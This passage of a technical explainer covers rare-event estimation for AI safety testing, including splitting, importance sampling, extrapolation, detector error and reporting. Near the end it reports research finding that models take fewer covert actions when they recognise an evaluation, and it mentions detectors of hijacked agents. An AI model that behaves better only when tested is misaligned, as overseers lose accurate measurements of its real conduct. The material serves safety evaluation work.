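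Suppose there are six levels, and a run that has reached one level has a 0.1 chance of reaching the next. The violation rate is then $0.1^6=10^{-6}$. With 1,000 independent runs per level, the squared relative standard error of each estimated fraction is $0.9/(0.1\times1{,}000)=0.009$. These add up to about 0.054 over the six levels, so the relative standard error of the estimated violation rate is $\sqrt{0.054}$, or about 23%. This takes 6,000 runs, most of them starting partway through an episode, while naive sampling needs about 19 million episodes for the same accuracy.

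The advantage grows as violations get rarer. For a rate of $10^{-9}$, nine levels with 1,500 runs each, or 13,500 runs in total, give the same relative error. Naive sampling would need about 19 billion episodes.

Real systems rarely meet these conditions. Many of the runs at the last level may descend from the same few early episodes, in which case they aren't independent and the true error is larger than 23%. The tester must also be able to save and restore the simulator's state. If the environment and policy are deterministic, copies of a saved state all continue identically, so the tester has to vary the starting conditions instead. This is usually done with a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, which makes small random changes while preserving the right distribution. If those changes explore the possibilities too slowly, the estimate will depend heavily on where the search began.

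The choice of score matters just as much. Uesato and colleagues didn't compare their method with classical rare-event methods because their failure signal was only yes or no, and such methods need a measure of intermediate progress. A score can also steer runs towards only some of the violations. If half of a robot's collisions follow a near miss and the other half come from sudden brake failures far from anyone, a score based on distance will concentrate most of the runs on near misses, and the estimate will usually be about half the true rate.

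Language models suit splitting in one respect, because a program can easily copy a partial answer and continue it in several ways. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that regularly shifts the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem more likely to lead to the rare event. Weighted-ensemble methods divide a partial answer's probability among its copies. If a partial answer represents 1% of the probability and the program makes ten copies, each copy represents 0.1%. The method samples only from the original model, so it doesn't require training a second one. It still needs a way to recognise promising beginnings, which may be hard if an answer looks harmless until its last few words.

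### Extrapolating from ordinary behaviour

Extrapolation can estimate the probability of a violation even when the tester has never seen one, whereas importance sampling and splitting both have to reach actual violations. The tester records a continuous quantity, such as a robot's distance from an obstacle, fits a distribution to it and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the violating range.

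The result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Suppose the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle is, on average, five standard deviations above zero. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the probability of a collision is about $2.9\times10^{-7}$. A Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation has slightly heavier tails and gives about $1.2\times10^{-4}$, which is roughly 400 times higher. The two curves look similar in the middle, where nearly all the data lie.

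Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling and extrapolation on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random prompts from eight distributions and estimated how often each model would choose a particular next token. They gave each method $2^{16}$ model calls and compared its estimates with reference probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which came from $2^{32}$ samples. At $10^{-9}$, that many samples should produce only about four hits, so the reference has a relative standard error of about 48%.

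Both of their importance-sampling methods search for prompts that raise the model's score for the target token. The simpler one adjusts the probability of each prompt token separately, according to its average effect on that score. It misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as when the target becomes likely only if the last two tokens match. The other takes a random walk through complete prompts, replacing one token at a time, and can find such combinations. It did better on the larger models. Dorman and colleagues apply a similar idea to complete answers, using MCMC to sample answers with unusual values of a chosen property more often.

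For extrapolation, Wu and Hilton used the model's activations just before it calculates its token scores. They split each prompt's activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across prompts, then combined each prompt's first part with every prompt's second part. With $2^{16}$ prompts this gives $2^{32}$ artificial combinations, and the estimate is the fraction that would produce the target token. Sorting let them count these combinations without checking each one. The estimate assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

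Importance sampling performed best, followed by this recombination method. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, did little better than guessing the same probability for every token.

However, this ranking includes a correction that requires reference probabilities, which a tester facing an unknown violation rate doesn't have. Many of the estimates were zero, where the error measure Wu and Hilton used is undefined, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the reference probabilities. To reduce overfitting, they scored each token using a curve fitted to the other tokens.

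Importance sampling also fails if violating inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a 256-bit output. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but treating the function as random gives a sensible estimate of $2^{-256}$ for the probability of that output.

### When the ranking depends on the penalty

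Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison in July 2026 without adjusting the estimates. They designed a measure of error that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. Wu and Hilton's measure penalises them heavily. If $\hat p$ is the estimate, it is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

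An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, whereas one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of prompts. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from ordinary prompts, then moves through a series of levels towards activations that would produce the target token. This avoids searching through text, where a small change can have an abrupt effect.

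When the penalties for underestimates and overestimates were about equal, the new method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate the rarest events. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for those events. A tester who considers a missed danger worse than a false alarm may therefore prefer recombination, but its estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

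The new method's advantage was concentrated among the rarest tokens, where the reference probabilities are least reliable. But noise in the reference doesn't explain most of the error. The standard deviation of the methods' errors across tokens was between 0.6 and 3.1 powers of ten (a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000), while the noise in the rarest reference values was about 0.19 powers of ten (a factor of about 1.5).

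Parulekar and Liu identify three ways their method departs from ideal splitting. The fitted distribution may not match the real activations, the random moves may not explore each level fully, and the search may reach activations that no prompt can produce. Their checks suggest that a poor fit in the tail caused the largest underestimates. All these experiments used models with at most four layers, prompts of independent random tokens and single-token violations, so they don't show how accurate the methods would be for a current model that holds conversations or uses tools.

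### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues used extrapolation for a different purpose, to predict the highest violation rate among the prompts a model would receive in deployment from a much smaller set of test prompts. For each test prompt, they calculated the probability of a particular harmful output, which can be so small that the model refuses in every sampled answer. They then fitted a line to the ten highest values and extended it to a larger number of prompts.

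The line relates the logarithm of the number of prompts to $-\ln(-\ln p_x)$, where $p_x$ is the violation rate for prompt $x$. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a violation rate above $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has a rate above $10^{-6}$. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and on a straight line it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 4.5 and then about 3.4. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore about $4\times10^{-4}$.

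Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all combinations of test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts.

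These forecasts assume that the deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that the trend continues beyond the test. If one prompt in a million contains a phrase that triggers a completely different behaviour, the ten worst of 900 ordinary prompts are unlikely to reveal it. People who change their prompts after each refusal also break the assumption, and Jones and colleagues excluded them from this experiment.

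*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each test prompt. It then uses those estimates to make a similar forecast of the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts will have a harmful-answer probability above a chosen limit. The estimates can cover many possible harmful answers instead of one fixed text, but their errors carry over into the forecast.

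### Estimating a rate from the network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton developed their methods, hopes to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights instead of from sampled inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every network has an explanation of its structure that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling, in about the same time. The explanation must be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. To prevent it from simply containing the answer, the full conjecture requires accurate estimates over many randomly chosen versions of the question.

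ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits, which has about $10^{30}$ possible inputs, too many to enumerate. Suppose only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance the circuit returns 1 for 49% of their 1,024 patterns. An explanation that identifies those ten bits lets the algorithm compute the exact average by checking only the 1,024 patterns. Sampling needs about 10,000 inputs just to distinguish 49% from 50%.

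With a budget of only 512 checks, the algorithm can check half the patterns and assume the rest are split evenly. If the outputs are effectively random, its typical error is about half that of sampling 512 inputs. Some networks may have little structure to exploit, so ARC aims only to match sampling in general.

Matching sampling isn't enough for rare violations, because an algorithm given the computation for $n$ runs can satisfy the conjecture with an average squared error of $p(1-p)/n$, the same as naive sampling. At $p=10^{-6}$, an accurate estimate would still take as much computation as hundreds of millions of runs. ARC hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network will do much better on trained networks, because training gives them more structure.

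In another of ARC's examples, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities roughly, and multiplying them gives $10^{-18}$. Observing the catastrophe itself would take about $10^{18}$ samples. But this calculation is valid only if the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

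ARC has made the most progress on random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks of fully connected layers. (The lead author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked with Hilton.) Without running any inputs through the network, its algorithm starts with the known input distribution and calculates how it changes from layer to layer. It tracks the means and variances of the activations, the correlations between them and, if more accuracy is needed, more complex relationships.

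This method provably needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width, once the network is wide enough. The proof assumes random weights, normally distributed inputs, a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small error tolerance. The guarantee is for the average over random networks, so the error on a particular network could still be large.

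The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports tests on networks with four hidden layers, 256 units per layer and ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, but the algorithm still beat sampling over a wide range of compute budgets. It sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations to reach the same accuracy. With about as much arithmetic as $N$ samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%. $N$ naive samples would have only about a 1% chance of including an event that rare. However, the algorithm often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers hadn't optimised it for the hardware.

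The method doesn't yet work on trained networks. Training can create complex relationships between activations that the algorithm would ignore, and a rare violation might depend on one of them. ARC hopes to build up an explanation of these relationships during training and pass it to the algorithm. In 2025 it reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained. It has no general method for finding such explanations.

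## Errors that more samples or more states do not remove

Every method described so far assumes that the detector, the model of the environment and the distribution of inputs are correct. If one of them is wrong, a longer test or a fuller enumeration makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. A reviewer should check the detector first, because false alarms can outnumber rare violations many times over.

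### False alarms and missed violations

Suppose the violation rate $p$ is one in a million, and the detector catches 90% of violations but also flags one in 10,000 clean episodes. Ten million episodes contain about ten violations. The detector flags about nine of them and about 1,000 clean episodes, so about 99% of the flags are false. A tester who reports the share of flagged episodes as the violation rate gets about $1.01\times10^{-4}$, about a hundred times the true rate.

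If $s$ is the share of violations that the detector catches and $q$ is its false-alarm rate, the flagged rate is

$$f=sp+q(1-p)$$

False alarms raise the estimate and missed violations lower it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true rate at which the two errors cancel. For violations, this rate is $p=q/(q+1-s)$, or about one in 1,000 for this detector. If the true rate is lower than that, the flagged rate overestimates it.

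Enumeration with the same detector repeats the error exactly and returns $1.01\times10^{-4}$ with no statistical uncertainty. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that their guaranteed bounds depend on the detector, and note that benchmarks and red teaming rely on the same detectors.

False alarms are already a problem when the event being detected is much more common. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, calculates that if 2% of citations were bad, GPT-5.1 would raise about 24 false alarms for each bad citation it caught. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranks a random attacked run above a random clean one 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of runs, the detector gave 12 false alerts for every true one. The result also depended on which clean runs the test included, because those that resembled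 attacks triggered more alerts.

For at least half the flags to be true, the fraction of violations the detector flags must be at least $(1-p)/p$ times the fraction of clean episodes it flags, where $p$ is the probability of a violation. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives this ratio as 99 for an event with a probability of 1%. At a probability of one in a million, the ratio is 999,999, so a detector that catches 90% of violations can flag at most one clean episode in 1.1 million.

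Validating a detector on examples that are mostly violations reveals little about its false alarms. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, used sudden price moves to detect economic announcements in three sets of candidate times. No detections were false when every candidate was a real announcement, 9% were false when 82% of candidates were real, and 81.7% were false when 10.5% were real. The detector accepted about 36% of candidates without an announcement, a rate that couldn't be measured on the first set because it had no such candidates.

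### Correcting the count or re-checking the flags

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for $p$:

$$p=\frac{f-q}{s-q}$$

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, with an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in $s$ and $q$, which are both estimated from a human-labelled calibration set. The correction works well for common failures. But when the failure rate is one in a million, a 1% error in $q$ shifts the estimate by about $1.1\times10^{-6}$, which is more than the rate itself. Measuring $q$ accurately enough to estimate that rate to within ±10% would take about 47 billion labelled clean episodes.

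*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes the same uncertainty in a test of whether a failure rate is below a limit. One example in the paper uses a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 answers labelled by a language model. With a limit of one in a million and the detector above, the paper's formula would require about 330 million human-labelled clean answers to give a perfect policy even a 50% chance of passing. Without a detector, people could support the same limit by reading three million answers and finding no violations.

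Re-checking every flagged episode is much more practical, because it removes the false alarms instead of estimating their number. To get the 384 confirmed violations needed for a ±10% estimate with this detector, the tester must run about 427 million episodes and review about 43,000 flags. The reviewers must be accurate, since wrongly confirming 1% of the false flags would roughly double the estimate. In an enumeration, they can review the most probable flagged outputs first, which may quickly cover most of the total flagged probability.

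Reviewers need a precise definition of the violation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI also warns that small differences in how it measures rare conversations can greatly change the reported rates.

Re-checking flagged episodes does not find missed violations, which leave this estimate 10% too low. Missed violations are hard to measure because only about one unflagged episode in ten million contains a violation. If a reviewer reads 10,000 unflagged episodes and finds no violations, the 95% upper limit on the rate of missed violations is 0.0003, or 300 times $p$, so a detector that misses nearly all violations could still pass this audit.

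The tester can instead run the detector on known violations, from red teaming or a weaker version of the policy, and count how many it catches. This gives a reliable detection rate only if the known violations resemble the unknown ones. The tester can also estimate the total number of violations from the overlap between two detectors. If one finds 90 violations, the other finds 80 and 72 appear on both lists, the estimated total is $90\times80/72=100$. This assumes that the detectors miss violations independently, so the estimate is too low if both miss the same subtle cases.

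### Errors in the environment model

Exact enumeration gives the wrong violation rate if the transition probabilities are wrong. The two-state robot from the earlier example moves between "clear" and "near", and the model gives each visit to "near" a 0.001 chance of a violation. The computed violation rate is 1/10,001. If the true chance per visit is 0.002, the true rate is 1/5,001, about twice as high. Doubling the 0.01 chance of moving from "clear" to "near" has the same effect, but moving 0.001 of probability from "done" to staying in "clear" raises the rate by only 1%. A simulator with the same wrong probabilities has the same wrong violation rate, and running more episodes does not correct it.

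The error can make the estimate too high or too low, but a model learned from limited data often misses rare transitions. In 1,000 visits to "near", a tester has a 37% chance of seeing no violation. A tester who then sets that transition's probability to zero in the model will compute a violation rate of exactly zero.

Measuring the 0.001 probability to within 10% takes about 384,000 visits to "near". The robot enters that state about once every 10 episodes, so ordinary operation would take about 3.84 million episodes, as many as measuring the violation rate directly. Enumeration saves real-world testing only if the tester can start the robot in "near" or knows the probability from another source.

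The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far such errors can accumulate. In plain terms, a model that is nearly right at every step is nearly right about the whole episode, but the possible error grows with the number of steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a version of the lemma that no general bound can improve on. Their proof shows that if the model misplaces at most a fraction $\delta$ of the probability at each step, the true and modelled state distributions overlap by at least $(1-\delta)^T$ after $T$ steps. The error in the violation rate is therefore at most

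$$1-(1-\delta)^T\le T\delta$$

An estimate of a one-in-a-million failure rate over 100 steps is guaranteed to be within 10% only if $\delta$ is about $10^{-9}$ or less. Ruling out even one unseen transition with that probability takes three billion visits to the state where it might occur.

The lemma gives a worst-case bound. When the robot's risk in "near" rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the bound on the error is nearly 5% over 50 steps. That is about 500 times the actual change, because the robot is rarely in "near". *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, because such bounds are tight, progress has to come from better ways of training the simulator.

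### Turning uncertain probabilities into a range

An interval Markov chain gives a narrower range of violation rates because it accounts for where the uncertainty lies. Each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value, and the solver finds the smallest and largest violation rates that those limits allow.

Suppose the robot's chance of moving from "clear" to "near" is between 0.008 and 0.012, and its chance of a violation from "near" is between 0.0005 and 0.002. To find the highest violation rate, the solver gives every transition its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous next states, up to their upper limits. From "near", the lower limits are 0.0005 for a violation and 0.998 for returning to "clear", so the remaining 0.0015 goes to the violation. Repeating this in each state until the values settle gives a violation rate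 of at most 0.00024. Assigning the remaining probability to the safest next states instead gives a rate of at least 0.00004.

*IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), a software package for interval models, computes a pessimistic and an optimistic probability. PRISM and Storm can also solve these models, according to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026). For rare events, Jegourel, Wang and Sun combine interval models with importance sampling (*Importance sampling of Interval Markov Chains*, 2018). Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues learn interval models with hidden states and use them to estimate risk while a system is running (*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, 2026).

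The range for $p$ is only as reliable as the limits the tester enters. If these are 95% confidence limits, the chance that they all hold at once can be well below 95%. The range can also be too wide. If the floor is either wet in every state or dry in every state, for example, the solver may still combine a wet floor in one state with a dry floor in the next.

The definition in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) requires every transition either to be impossible or to have a lower probability limit above zero. If a model leaves out a real transition because nobody has observed it, both ends of the range become unreliable. A deliberately pessimistic model avoids underestimating the risk. Goodall and Belardinelli describe this as the usual approach for classical shields, one that restricts them to known environments or simple safety rules.

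### When the inputs change

A violation rate applies only to the distribution of situations used to calculate it. Suppose a policy always fails in one unusual situation, which occurs with probability $10^{-8}$ in testing and $10^{-4}$ in use. All other violations together have a probability of $10^{-6}$ in both. The violation rate is then $1.01\times10^{-6}$ in testing and about $1.01\times10^{-4}$ in use, a hundred times higher. Exact enumeration over the test distribution would still give the lower rate.

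If the test concentrates on difficult cases, the estimated failure rate will be too high instead. GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose those cases because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

The best remedy is to calculate a separate rate for each kind of situation, then weight those rates by how often each situation occurs in use. If those frequencies change later, the tester can update the weights without running the policy again. Measuring how often an unusual situation occurs is easier than measuring the violation rate. At a frequency of $10^{-4}$, it takes about 3.8 million logged episodes to estimate it to within 10%. Reweighting does not help with situations the test never included.

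Changing the policy can also change the distribution, so logs from an old version may not represent what a new version will face. For language models, the length limit can also hide failures. Wadhwa and colleagues count an answer that reaches the limit as complete, so a 32-token test misses a violation that would begin at token 33.

A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being evaluated. The failure rate measured in a recognisable test can therefore be lower than the rate in deployment, however many episodes the test includes.

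### Checking the whole calculation

The most informative check on a sampler is to run it on a version of the problem small enough to enumerate. For the robot among people, a 5 × 5 grid with two people has 15,625 states. The tester computes the exact rate, runs the sampler 1,000 times and counts how many of its 95% intervals contain that rate. The count should be about 950, and anything below about 930 suggests a fault. A count above 950 may only mean that the intervals are wider than necessary, as *Uncertainty quantification and confidence intervals for naive rare event estimators* finds for the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval.

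Violations should remain rare in the small version, or the check won't test how the sampler handles rare events. The check can expose a faulty weight, correlated episodes or a bad stopping rule, but it won't reveal a kind of violation that occurs only in the full problem, such as one that importance sampling has missed.

Planting violations at a known rate tests both the detector and the record-keeping. Suppose the tester inserts a known violation into each episode with probability 1 in 100,000. Ten million episodes should then contain 100 planted violations, give or take 20. If only 50 appear in the results, the detector may be missing some, or the software may be discarding episodes that crash. The tester removes the planted violations from the final count. The tester can also check for false alarms by running the detector on episodes that are certain to contain no violations, where every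 flag is an error.

Comparing two independent implementations can reveal mistakes in the calculation. Huang and colleagues found that two ways of averaging the same 335 events gave 0.40 and 0.10. They traced the difference to a formula that divides by numbers close to zero and has no finite expected value, although its results had looked stable each time they ran it. Agreement is weaker evidence if both implementations use the same detector or transition probabilities. When a sampler and an exact solver disagree, the solver's numerical tolerance is another possible cause.

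### What to report

A report of a rare violation rate should state the following, shown here with two made-up examples.

| Item | Sampled rate for a language model | Computed rate for a robot and two people |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The answer contains a valid company password | The robot and a person are in the same cell within 100 steps |
| Distribution | Random prompts from one month of logs, one answer each, temperature 1, at most 500 tokens | Random starting cells, with stated probabilities for each person's moves |
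| Episodes or states | 427 million independent episodes, a number fixed in advance | All 64 million states |
| Interval or unresolved mass | 384 confirmed violations; 95% interval of $9.0\times10^{-7}$ to $1.1\times10^{-6}$ after correcting for misses | No unresolved mass; a range for $p$ if the move probabilities are uncertain |
| Numerical tolerance | Not applicable | 100 exact update steps, with rounding error only |
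| Detector error | Reviewers checked all 43,000 flags; the detector caught 900 of 1,000 planted violations | None, because the rule compares exact positions |

If nobody has measured the detector's error, the report should say so, because readers may otherwise assume that it is zero.
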